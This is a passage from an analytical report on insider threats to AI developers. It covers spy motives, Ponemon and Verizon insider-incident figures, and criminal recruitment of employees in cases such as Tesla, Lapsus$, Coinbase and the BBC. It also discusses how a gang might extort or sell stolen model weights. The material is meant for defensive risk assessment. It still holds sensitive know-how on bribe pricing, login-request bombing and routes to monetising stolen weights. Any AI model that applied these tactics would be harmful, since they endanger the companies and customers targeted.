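Money is the leading motive in every period, but the study's summary understates its role. In the summary, money makes up 28% of the motives recorded for the most recent group, down from 41% for the earliest. But many people had more than one motive. Coders recorded 134 motives for the 67 people who began after 1989, and 37 of those motives were money, so money was a motive for 55% of these people. Coders also recorded more motives per person over time, from about 1.5 in the earliest group to 2 in the latest, which tends to lower each motive's share of the total even if just as many people have it. Money did become less common as a motive after the 1980s, but the share of people motivated by it fell less than the published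 percentages did.

Just over half of the 209 had more than one motive, as did two-thirds of those who began after 1989. This supports Burkett's complaint about one-word explanations, although the higher share after 1989 may partly reflect fuller press coverage of recent cases.

Divided loyalty has grown more in importance than any other motive, and it is now the sole or primary motive almost as often as money is. Part of the growth comes from a change in what PERSEREC counts. Classic espionage, in which someone passes national security secrets to a foreign government, fell from 94% of cases in the earliest group to 78% in the latest, as authorities came to treat leaks, economic espionage and acting as an unregistered foreign agent more like spying. Of the 30 people in the latest group who were motivated by divided loyalty, 13 were born in the United States, so an AI developer that watched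 only its foreign-born researchers would miss people like them.

Espionage usually paid badly. Among people who began spying after 1989 and whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, in many cases because the authorities caught them before they could deliver. Nobody in that group made a million dollars. A model's weights might fetch far more than most of the documents these people took, so their earnings are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay an AI insider.

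### Volunteers and recruits

In Herbig's data, 120 of the 207 American spies whose route into espionage is known volunteered, and the other 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives, rather than intelligence officers, recruited 30 of those 87.

Self-initiated insiders made up an even larger share in the British study described earlier, the 2013 CPNI Insider Data Collection Study, which covered cases from the UK and overseas. NPSA reports that 76% of the cases were self-initiated and 6% were infiltration, so outsiders recruited or exploited employees in at most 18%. Outsiders recruited or induced a similarly small share, 14%, of the insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's American court cases.

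Recruits make up 42% of the American spies, and the kind of crime probably explains the gap. An employee can commit fraud or take code to a new job without anyone's help, but a spy needs someone to pass secrets to, and intelligence services actively look for people who can provide them. For an AI developer, the British and court figures are probably the better guide to ordinary theft of code and insights. When a foreign government wants the weights, the share of recruits could be closer to the figure for American spies, or higher.

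### How common is coercion?

Blackmail hardly appears in the espionage files, though films and security briefings give it a large role. Coercion played some part in 11 of Herbig's 209 cases and was the sole or primary motive in five, all of which began before 1980. She gives two reasons for the decline. After the Berlin Wall fell, Moscow could no longer threaten people in the West through relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, the threat of exposure lost its force. Burkett adds that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are angry, do as little as they can and may turn on the officer who runs them.

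The true figure could be higher, because the files omit people who gave in to blackmail and were never caught, as well as people who refused and quietly reported the threat. When an officer uses both payments and threats, the payments leave bank records, but the threats may leave no record. Many of the people in the files also held security clearances, which the government grants only after checking applicants for debts, foreign ties and other sources of pressure. Most staff at AI developers have not gone through that screening.

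However, there are reasons to doubt that the undercount is huge. Defendants facing prison have a strong incentive to plead coercion, so cases that reach court should, if anything, show more of it. Of the 67 people who began after 1989, 31 had foreign relatives, yet coercion appears in only two of those 67 cases. For an AI developer, coercion looks uncommon, but it could still matter a great deal if a government chose the right person.

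### Motives told after arrest

Motive is the least reliable part of these records. Herbig warns that spies tend to describe themselves favorably once caught, and for some of them there is no other evidence. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who sold documents to Kuo, denied in court that he had done it for money and blamed alcohol and gambling. Herbig still lists money first, followed by his wish to please a generous friend and his hope of a partnership in a consulting firm. Hanssen's motives are unusually well documented because his letters to his Russian handlers date from before his arrest. In 2000 he complained to them of their silence and of "a long and lonely time".

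A spy's motive also affects the chance of getting caught, which distorts the totals. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. Montes had no unexplained income to draw attention. FBI stings also raise the share of cases motivated by money, because an undercover agent who offers cash will mostly catch people who want cash. Money may therefore be a less common motive among all spies than among known ones. The most recent group is also incomplete, since some people who started after 1989 may still be spying undetected.

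The people in PERSEREC's records differ greatly from an AI company's staff. Most worked for the government or the armed forces, and all were American citizens, because PERSEREC leaves out foreign nationals even when they took part in the same plot. For most of the period, they were stealing state secrets for a Cold War adversary. Motives such as wanting to help a friend or feeling ownership of one's work could well be more common in an industry where people change employers often and publish much of what they do.

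The files also contain no comparison group of employees who had the same motives but did not spy. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 staff, ten of whom are spies, and 30% of all staff badly want money. Money played a part for 65% of the spies in Herbig's files, so about six or seven of the ten would be among those 30,000 people. Each of the 30,000 would then have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the staff as a whole. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for grievance, divided loyalty or any other motive at an AI developer.

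## Surveys and breach records: how often insiders cause harm and what it costs

The espionage files help explain why insiders act, but they don't show how often insiders harm ordinary companies or how much this costs. Most of the figures in circulation come from two annual publications. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, asks companies what insider incidents cost them, and the telecoms company Verizon collects records of data breaches. Ponemon's latest survey reports an average of about 25 insider incidents a year per organisation. In Verizon's latest records, insiders caused only about one breach in eight.

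### What companies told Ponemon

For the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. All 354 had suffered at least one serious insider incident. DTEX, which sells software for spotting risky behaviour by employees, sponsored the study. The survey ran for two months and ended in September 2025, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026).

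Ponemon defines an insider incident as one that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems, even if no outsider obtains anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, the negligent type covers both employees who ignore IT department warnings and those who press the wrong button by accident. Malicious insiders use their access for harmful, unethical or illegal purposes. In the remaining cases, an outsider steals an employee's login, often by phishing. DTEX calls these employees "outsmarted", and they are at most unwitting insiders.

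Negligence accounts for 53% of the incidents, malice for 27% and stolen credentials for 20%. The cost per incident varies little, at $747,107 for negligence, $742,125 for malice and $842,462 for stolen credentials, even though a thief who chooses what to take might be expected to do more damage than someone who makes a mistake. This is probably because the survey mainly measures the cost of responding. Ponemon adds up what organisations spend on monitoring, investigation, containment and repair, and containment alone averages $247,587 per incident. Technology makes up 30% of the total, including licences and part of the purchase price of security tools, so a company that buys more monitoring software may report more expensive incidents. Ponemon also includes lost revenue, but a company that lost a design document last month can hardly know what sales it will lose over the next three years.

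Organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident, down from 81 in the previous edition. At 25.4 incidents a year, an average organisation has about 4.7 open at any time (25.4 × 67 / 365). Organisations that took less than 30 days spent $14.2 million a year on insider incidents, and those that took more than 90 days spent $21.9 million. Ponemon concludes that faster containment saves money, which is probably true, but serious incidents also take longer to contain, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

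Some of Ponemon's published numbers are inconsistent. Ponemon analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, an average of 21.2 per organisation, but its averages for the separate incident types add up to 25.4. With the lower average, the yearly cost per organisation would be about $16.2 million instead of the published $19.5 million. Ponemon's summary also gives the cost of a malicious incident as $4.7 million in one place and $742,125 in another. The larger figure is the yearly cost of all malicious incidents per organisation.

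Organisations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year, or more than $17,800 per employee, while those with over 75,000 employees spent less than $380 per employee. Few small companies could afford to spend that much every year, so those in the sample are probably unusual.

DTEX also reports that programmes to manage insider risk prevented an average of seven incidents per organisation in 2025 and avoided $8.2 million in costs. That is about $1.17 million for each prevented incident, about 50% more than the average cost of an incident that did happen. The programmes may stop the worst cases, but the savings are an estimate of what events that never took place would have cost, and some of the people interviewed presumably work on the programmes. According to the survey, behaviour monitoring, which DTEX sells, saves $5.1 million a year. DTEX has an obvious commercial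 interest in reporting large losses and large savings, though none of this shows that it influenced the answers.

Comparisons between editions need care too. In DTEX's *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025), 81% of organisations had an insider-risk programme, against 63% a year later. Companies are unlikely to have shut down their programmes on that scale, so either the sample or the question probably changed. In the 2020 edition, which IBM published, a negligent incident cost $307,111 and an incident with stolen credentials cost nearly three times as much. The difference is now only 13%. The order by frequency, however, is the same in the 2020 and 2026 editions. Of the 4,716 incidents in the 2020 edition, careless staff caused 2,962, malicious insiders caused 1,105, and the other 649 involved credential theft.

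### What Verizon records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 31,861 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors supply the data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. Verizon calls an event an incident if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, which was true of 22,625 of the incidents.

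Verizon attributes 12% of the breaches to internal actors, which it defines as employees, independent contractors and interns. It counts former employees as external actors and puts suppliers, hosting companies and outsourced IT support in a separate "partner" category. The 12% would therefore exclude two of the insiders who matter most to an AI developer, engineers at its cloud provider and researchers who have recently left.

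The internal share was 18% a year earlier. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware and on large extortion and espionage campaigns, nearly all carried out by outsiders, so the fall doesn't show that employees became more careful or honest. If insiders caused 2,000 breaches in both years while the total rose from 11,000 to 17,000, their share would fall from 18% to 12%.

Most internal breaches are accidents. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to errors and 766 to misuse of access. Sending something to the wrong recipient accounts for 61% of the errors. Others include losing a device and putting a data store on the internet without access controls. Personal data was involved in 98% of the error breaches, partly because the law often requires organisations to disclose leaks of personal data but seldom leaks of their own trade secrets. If an AI researcher emailed a training recipe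 to the wrong person, Verizon's data would probably not include the case.

Most breaches classed as misuse are not malicious. The recorded motive was convenience in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. That employee, much like the invented engineer who copied training code, is a negligent insider in the terms used here.

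If 60% of the misuse breaches, about 460, are counted as careless, there are roughly 2,210 careless breaches and 306 malicious ones. Malicious insiders would then have caused about 1.4% of all breaches, and some 30 breaches in the whole collection would be espionage by insiders. These figures are rough because contributors often know little about the person responsible. Verizon could give the insider's job for only 89 of the misuse breaches, and the motive may be missing for many as well.

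The differences between industries are large:

| Industry or group | Breaches | Share with an internal actor |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 2,410 | 44% |
| Education | 1,252 | 22% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 19% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 12% |
| Information, including software publishers | 1,099 | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% |
| Professional services, including research | 2,558 | 3% |
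| Retail | 806 | 1% |
| Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, all industries | 7,152 | About 0% |

Governments send out many letters, and misdelivery makes up 88% of their errors. They also have to report more kinds of incident, in more detail, than most companies. Public administration accounts for roughly two-fifths of internal breaches in the collection, and without it the internal share would fall from 12% to about 8%. An AI developer could reasonably count as either an information company or a research company, so its benchmark could be 11% or 3%.

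The regional figures are an even less reliable measure of how people behave. Internal actors appear in 20% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 12% in North America, and 1% in both Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Employees in Asia are unlikely to be 20 times as careful as employees in Europe. Verizon warns that its data for a region depend on disclosure laws and on where its contributors do business. Similarly, staff at small companies do make mistakes, but their companies enter the dataset mostly through ransomware attacks. The last row of the table is therefore not evidence that an AI start-up with 300 employees has little to fear from insiders.

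### Why the two seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from percentages with different bases. Ponemon divides insider incidents among types of insider, while Verizon divides all breaches among insiders, outsiders and partners. A company could have 25 insider incidents a year and still find that outsiders caused most of its confirmed breaches. Verizon also doesn't know how many organisations had no breach that year, so its data can't show any company's yearly risk. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against treating a share of breaches as a probability of attack. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, for example, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

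The totals depend most on whether stolen credentials count as an insider risk. Ponemon counts them, but Verizon treats the person using the password as an external actor. Attackers used stolen credentials in 36% of Verizon's breaches, so Ponemon's rule would raise Verizon's insider share from 12% to nearly half. Under Verizon's rule, Ponemon's average organisation would have 20.1 insider incidents a year instead of 25.4, and the yearly cost would fall from $19.5 million to about $15 million. Verizon also reports a "human element", meaning that someone was deceived or made a mistake, in 62% of breaches. Under a broad definition of "insider", that figure could be reported as the insider share too.

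Even without the stolen credentials, Ponemon and Verizon differ on the balance between carelessness and malice. Ponemon reports 2.2 negligent incidents for every malicious one, counting rule-breaking for convenience as negligence. Counted the same way, Verizon's ratio rises from 2.3 errors for every case of misuse to about seven to one. The government's misdirected letters probably explain part of the gap. Another part may come from sabotage and fraud, which Ponemon can count as insider incidents even if no data gets out.

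Ponemon's average also covers only organisations that had already suffered an insider incident. PwC UK's *Insider Risk* (2026) found that 33% of its survey respondents had an insider-related incident in the previous 12 months. If a third of all organisations lost $19.5 million a year and the rest lost nothing, the average would be about $6.5 million. The two surveys define incidents differently, so this is only a rough guide to how much the selection of organisations could affect the average.

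Ponemon's cost estimates vary widely with the definition and the sponsor. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* describes a Ponemon study for OPSWAT, a security company that sells file-scanning products. That study put the average cost of breaches involving files at $2.7 million per incident. IBM's annual study of data breaches, produced with Ponemon, put a malicious insider incident at $4.92 million in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 6.6 times the figure in the DTEX study. The obvious reason is that a full data breach is a much bigger event than a typical insider incident. Multiplying IBM's cost by Ponemon's 6.3 malicious incidents would give $31 million a year and lead to the wrong conclusion that malicious insiders cost three times as much as careless ones.

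Both sources miss incidents that nobody detected. A misdirected email often comes to light because the recipient replies, but an employee who copies files she is allowed to read may leave nothing that looks wrong. Verizon describes insider breaches as very hard to detect in real time and recommends checking what people with sensitive access did before they resigned, a step that caught many of the breaches in its collection. Ponemon's data would imply equal numbers of malicious and negligent incidents if companies were 46% as likely to notice the malicious ones (6.3 / 13.8 ≈ 0.46). Nobody knows the true ratio of detection rates, but 46% isn't an extreme assumption.

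Neither set of headline figures has a separate category for coerced insiders. Verizon does cite research by NetClean, a company that detects illegal and extremist material on work computers. Across almost 270,000 machines, the research found that about one employee in 500 had used a work device to view material that could expose them to blackmail. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would have about ten such employees. The research estimates how many employees might be vulnerable but doesn't measure how many outsiders try to exploit them.

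The two sources are not completely independent, since DTEX also contributes data to Verizon. But in both, carelessness is more common than malice among the cases that companies discover.

### Multiplying frequency by cost

Ponemon's figures are detailed enough to calculate an expected yearly loss for each type. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical 1% yearly chance that an insider steals an AI developer's model weights, causing a $5 billion loss.

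| Type | Expected incidents per year | Average cost | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |
| Theft of weights (invented figures) | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |

Without the last row, negligence costs more than the other two types together, entirely because it is so frequent. Malicious insiders come second and stolen credentials third, but the gap of about $0.2 million between them is too small to mean much, given the survey's inconsistencies.

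When the last row is included, theft of the weights accounts for 72% of the expected loss, although it happens once a century on average. If the thief is a malicious insider, the expected loss from malicious insiders rises from $4.7 million to $54.7 million a year, the most of any type. If the thief is an outsider with an employee's password, stolen credentials rank first instead, at $54.5 million a year. The ranking of insider types therefore depends almost entirely on who is most likely to steal the weights, which neither source measures.

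The comparison also depends on the assumed 1% chance of theft. At one chance in a thousand a year, the expected loss from theft is $5 million, slightly more than Ponemon's figure for ordinary malicious incidents and about half its figure for negligence. The expected loss from theft equals the negligence figure at about one chance in 485 ($10.3 million / $5 billion ≈ 0.2%). Everything Ponemon and Verizon have published is compatible with a chance of one in 200, at which a board should worry most about theft, and with a chance of one in 2,000, at which it should worry most about carelessness.

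The $5 billion is also a guess, but losses in the billions do happen. Verizon cites an estimated cost of £1.9 billion for the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the company's production for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations. That estimate is more than 2,000 times the cost of Ponemon's average insider incident.

Ponemon's survey is poorly suited to detecting such a loss. One $5 billion theft among its 354 organisations would raise the average yearly cost by $14.1 million, from $19.5 million to $33.6 million, so the published average almost certainly includes no such theft. Its absence is reassuring only if many of the organisations have something worth $5 billion to steal. If only five did, one year without a theft would be very weak evidence against a 1% risk, since even the fifty company-years in the earlier example could not rule out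 a 5% risk.

### What this means for an AI developer

An AI developer can reasonably expect careless staff to cause most of the insider incidents it discovers. Careless staff caused most incidents in several editions of Ponemon's survey and in Verizon's records, although the two sources use different definitions, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to be more careful than other people. The dollar figures are much less useful, because Ponemon's technology and software companies spent $24.2 million a year on insider incidents but most of them have nothing comparable to a leading model's weights.

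The kind of carelessness matters more to a developer than the total. Misaddressed email is the most common error in Verizon's records, and can carry a design document but not terabytes of weights. Unsecured data stores are less common, at 13% of errors, but could expose both. Employees also paste confidential material into outside AI tools. In 858,440 such events, flagged by software that watches for data leaving a company, source code was the most common type of data, and 3.2% involved research or technical documents. Such code and documents can contain algorithmic insights, though these events are policy violations and Verizon did not confirm that anyone misused the data.

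The Ponemon and Verizon reports are almost no help in estimating the chance that someone steals a developer's model weights, because they record past incidents at thousands of organisations, almost none of which had such a file. A developer's risk depends on how many people can copy its weights, how closely it watches those people, and how hard a competitor or foreign government is trying to reach them. Two companies could face the same risk of theft even if one has 14 careless incidents a year and the other has none.

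## Criminal groups that recruit employees

Criminal groups often recruit employees in the open, so this kind of insider threat leaves more public evidence than most. The groups post adverts, some of the people they approach tell their employer or the press, and a few cases reach court. Most of these groups make money by extortion. They copy a company's files and threaten to publish them, or they use ransomware to encrypt the files and demand payment to unlock them. Both methods require access to the company's network, which an employee can sell them.

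### From Tesla to Lapsus$

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he had met years earlier. He wanted the employee to put malware on Tesla's network so that his associates could copy data and demand a ransom. Fortune (2020) describes the employee as a Russian immigrant with no criminal record. Two weeks after the message, Kriuchkov travelled to the United States and spent a few days sightseeing with him.

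According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, Kriuchkov promised to pay the employee $1 million once the malware was in place. SecurityWeek's report on the sentencing, *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*, gives the offer as $500,000. The employee would have received either a quarter or an eighth of the $4 million the gang hoped to extort. The employee instead told Tesla, which called the FBI. A judge sentenced Kriuchkov to ten months in custody, most of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 in restitution.

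Other groups recruited more cheaply, without sending anyone abroad. In 2021 LockBit 2.0, a gang that supplies ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, changed the desktop wallpaper on the computers it encrypted. According to Trend Micro, the new wallpaper offered "millions of dollars" and anonymity to insiders who provided credentials and access. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says LockBit would also pay people to open a phishing email or start the malware by hand. LockBit had already attacked the companies whose employees saw the wallpaper, so the offer was probably more useful for reaching people with access elsewhere, such as outside IT contractors. No insider is publicly known to have collected the money.

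Lapsus$, an extortion group whose apparent leader was 17, had more success. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) found that he had offered staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs". *Lapsus$ Ransomware Group is hiring, it announced recruitment of insiders* (Paganini, 2022) describes the group's March 2022 advertisement for people who could sell it remote access to Microsoft, Apple, IBM and the games company EA. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ had got into some organisations by recruiting their employees or their suppliers' employees. A recruit only had to hand over a password and approve a login, or install a remote-control program.

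Lapsus$ also took some of Microsoft's source code through a single compromised account, though Microsoft did not say whether the account's owner had helped. The group boasted about the theft on Telegram, a messaging service, before the download had finished, which allowed Microsoft to stop it.

### Coinbase, the BBC and CrowdStrike

In the most damaging of these cases, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025, criminals paid customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and identity documents. The agents worked for contractors, including TaskUs, an outsourcing company with a service centre in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced the bribery to what appears to be a loose network of young English-speaking hackers known as the Comm.

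Criminals used the stolen records to pose as Coinbase staff and talk customers into transferring their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase for keeping the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025, police in Hyderabad arrested a former support agent, according to The Week (2025).

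TaskUs and lawyers for Coinbase customers disagree about how far the bribery spread. The lawyers allege that the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, that one agent took as many as 200 photographs in a day, and that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, including team leaders. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), TaskUs said it had found only two employees who stole data. At the alleged rate, an agent would have earned $40,000 for 200 photographs, or roughly five to seven years' wages at TaskUs. Paying that rate for all 69,000 customers would have cost the hackers $13.8 million, so they probably paid less for most of the records.

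In July 2025, someone claiming to recruit for the ransomware gang Medusa messaged Joe Tidy, a BBC cyber correspondent, and offered him 15% of any ransom in exchange for access to his work computer. Tidy recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'* that he consulted an editor and then pretended to be interested. The recruiter raised the offer to 25%, predicted a ransom in the tens of millions, and proposed a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a guarantee. The recruiter had apparently chosen Tidy in the mistaken belief that he had high-level access to the BBC's systems.

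When Tidy stalled, the gang bombarded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one by mistake or out of irritation. If he had pressed the wrong button, the gang would have got in through an unwitting insider after failing to recruit a malicious one. The BBC disconnected him from its systems, and the recruiter apologised and later disappeared.

In October 2025 the security company CrowdStrike dismissed an employee who had shared screenshots with outsiders. Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* reports that a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published the screenshots as proof that it had broken into CrowdStrike through a supplier. The hackers said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network. They also said he had sent them authentication cookies, small files that keep a user logged in, but BeyondMachines' *CrowdStrike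 fires employee being caught sharing screenshots with Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters gang* reports that CrowdStrike had already shut off his access. The group then offered $50,000 to recruit more CrowdStrike employees.

| Year | Group | Whom it approached | What it wanted | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kriuchkov and associates | A Tesla employee | Malware on the network | $1 million or $500,000 | He reported it |
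| 2021 | LockBit 2.0 | Anyone who saw its wallpaper | Logins or help with an infection | "Millions of dollars" | No known recruit |
| 2021–22 | Lapsus$ | Telecoms staff, later also software companies' | Remote access and "inside jobs" | Up to $20,000 a week to telecoms staff | Microsoft confirmed some recruits |
| 2024–25 | Hackers apparently from the Comm | Coinbase's support contractors | Customer records | Allegedly $200 per photograph | Data on 69,000 customers |
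| 2025 | Medusa | A BBC reporter | Access to his computer | 15%, then 25% of a ransom, with a $55,000 deposit | Failed |
| 2025 | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters | A CrowdStrike insider | Network access | $25,000, by the hackers' account | Screenshots, but no breach |

The largest offers in the table failed, while the smallest payment, repeated many times, led to the most harm. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that the Coinbase agents only had to copy information they looked at every day, while the Tesla employee and the BBC reporter would have had to help attack their own employers.

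Some more recent cases involve people the victims had hired to protect them. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), three employees of DigitalMint and Sygnia, firms that help companies respond to ransomware, pleaded guilty to working secretly with the BlackCat ransomware gang. They passed on clients' negotiating positions and insurance limits, so the gang knew how much each client could pay.

### What the adverts measure

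Adverts for insiders are common, but nobody knows how many lead to a deal. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) counted 927 unique posts about insiders in October 2026, mostly on Telegram. Retail accounted for 192 of them, telecoms for 108, finance for 101 and technology for 69. NordStellar found 25 posts seeking insiders in a year, according to BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web*. At October's rate, Flashpoint would find about 11,000 a year, more than 400 times as many. The two companies search in different places, and Flashpoint also counts posts by insiders advertising themselves, so either number would be a poor measure of how many employees take bribes.

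Many of the posts come from people who say they are insiders with something to sell. In July 2026 they wrote 75% of the posts in Flashpoint's collection, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. The genuine ones are self-initiated insiders rather than recruited employees. Flashpoint could not verify the claims, and some of the sellers may be swindlers with no access.

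Survey evidence is no firmer. ITPro reports that in a British survey by the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas, one person in eight said they had sold company logins or knew someone who had. The share who had sold logins themselves could be much lower. If ten other people knew of each seller, for example, one in eight would correspond to about one seller in 90.

Refused approaches rarely become public, since someone who ignores a stranger's message has little reason to tell anyone. The BBC case became public because the gang happened to pick a journalist, and the Tesla case because the employee reported it and prosecutors brought charges. Successful bribes can also be hard to detect, because a login that an employee sold looks the same in the records as one that a hacker stole. Some of the stolen-credential cases in Ponemon's and Verizon's figures may therefore involve a malicious insider.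 The Medusa recruiter told Tidy that insiders had helped with attacks on a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Why gangs buy access

A gang can often get into a company without an insider, so it will pay for one only if the help is worth more than it costs. If a $10,000 login raises the chance of collecting a $2 million ransom by two percentage points, it adds $40,000 to the gang's expected income. Some of LockBit's affiliates, the criminals who carried out its attacks, kept up to 80% of each ransom but bought access from intermediaries, according to Heimdal Security. Recruiting insiders directly would have cut out the intermediaries.

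Criminal groups usually offer insiders modest sums. Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* found typical offers of $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access or specific information. Matt Hull of the security company NCC Group told SecurityBrief that groups such as Medusa can afford to pay insiders, but smaller gangs often can't.

These prices are high relative to the wages of support and contract staff, which explains much of the interest in recruiting them. TaskUs agents in India earned $500 to $700 a month, so $10,000 would be well over a year's pay. An engineer on $500,000 a year earns that in about a week. Support agents also have to open customer records to do their jobs, so a dishonest agent's activity can look normal. Photographing the screen with a phone leaves no trace on the computer.

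A large workforce also gives criminal groups more chances to find someone who will accept a bribe. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase account. If each had a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, independently of the others, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would accept (1 − 0.99^226). In a group of ten, the chance would be just under 10%. Assuming independence understates the employer's risk, because one corrupt employee can recruit others, as the Coinbase customers' lawyers allege.

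High-level staff are still more valuable to a gang when it can recruit them. According to TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, criminals most value people who can approve a payment, restore an account or switch off a fraud check. An outsider with a stolen password would struggle to do those things convincingly.

### Why a promised share may never arrive

A gang that offers an insider a share of the ransom pays nothing if the attack fails, so the insider carries most of the risk. The insider gets paid only if the break-in works, the victim pays, and the gang keeps its word. Suppose a gang offers 25% of a $20 million ransom, or $5 million. If the chances of those three conditions being met are one in three, one in four and one in two, the offer is worth about $208,000 on average, and the insider has a 23 in 24 chance of getting nothing.

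Victims often refuse to pay, as Coinbase did. DeGrazia, summarising figures from Coveware, which handles ransomware cases, notes that victims are paying less often, though the sums are still large when they do. An insider who is cheated cannot easily go to the police, and may not know how much the victim paid. Medusa offered a deposit to try to overcome insiders' distrust, and TrendAI found that brokers in the insider market now offer escrow, in which a third party, usually also a criminal, holds the money until both sides have done their part.

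### What a gang could do with an AI developer's secrets

No criminal group is publicly known to have bribed an employee of an AI developer. TrendAI, which sells security products, predicts that AI companies will be the next high-value target because of their model weights, training data and privileged access, but it gives no example. In a job advert quoted in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as among the world's most attractive targets for state attackers and advanced criminal groups. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic focuses more on other outsiders, warning of applicants with false identities and of pressure on staff from state-backed actors and competitors (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

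Customer data is probably the easiest thing for a gang to exploit. Exploiting it takes no computing power or AI expertise, and people type things into chatbots that they would pay to keep private. A support contractor with access to customers' accounts could supply the data the way the Coinbase agents did.

Source code can be used for extortion too. In 2021 hackers stole 780 gigabytes of code from EA and demanded money not to publish it. They had bought a stolen login and then deceived an IT support worker, who became an unwitting insider. If a gang published an AI developer's code, competitors could read the algorithmic insights in it. The amount stolen from EA was also not much smaller than the terabytes that RAND estimated for a leading model in 2024.

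Stolen weights are harder to turn into money. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not profit from selling access to the model. Even a state such as Russia would lack the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price, and a gang would have far less hardware than a state. The developer could also recognise its own model, for example by training it beforehand to respond to a secret passphrase. Free alternatives further reduce what a thief could charge. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best downloadable models were about six months behind the best closed ones. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can modify one of those downloadable models.

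That leaves extortion, which does not require the gang to run or sell the model. The gang could threaten to publish the weights, and the developer would have to consider both its lost investment and the harm others might do with the model. If publication would cost the developer $5 billion, as in the earlier example, a demand for 1% of that would be $50 million, more than twice what the hackers demanded from Coinbase. However, a developer that paid would have only the gang's promise to delete the files and no way to verify that it had.

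A gang would also need an insider who can access the model weights. A support contractor can't, and if a developer requires two people to authorise access, as Anthropic does, one corrupt engineer isn't enough. If ten people had access and each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least two would accept is about 0.4%. A gang could also try to recruit engineers at cloud companies. Check Point found adverts offering up to $10,000 for insiders at cloud providers, although nothing suggests that the buyers were looking for AI models.

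### Selling to a state

However, a gang need not use the weights itself if a government will buy them. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more. At Medusa's rate of 25%, an insider's share of $100 million would be $25 million, a large sum even for a well-paid engineer and a thousand times what the hackers said they had offered at CrowdStrike.

Banerjee offers the figure tentatively and doubts that stolen weights would be worth so much to most buyers. Stolen weights compete with open models, and they reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. The exception is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. A country that was behind could use a stolen copy for its own research, and no downloadable model would be a substitute.

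Finding a buyer is also difficult. Charlton and Orr, the two American engineers who tried to sell military secrets, both ended up dealing with the FBI. A gang offering weights would run the same risk, and it would have to prove that the files were genuine without handing them over. A government with a capable intelligence service might prefer to approach the employee itself, but it could also use a gang to hide its involvement. The employee would then think he was selling a login to ordinary criminals, and that mistake might clear him of a charge of economic espionage even though the government had obtained the weights.

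## Employees accused of taking AI secrets to rivals or their own start-ups

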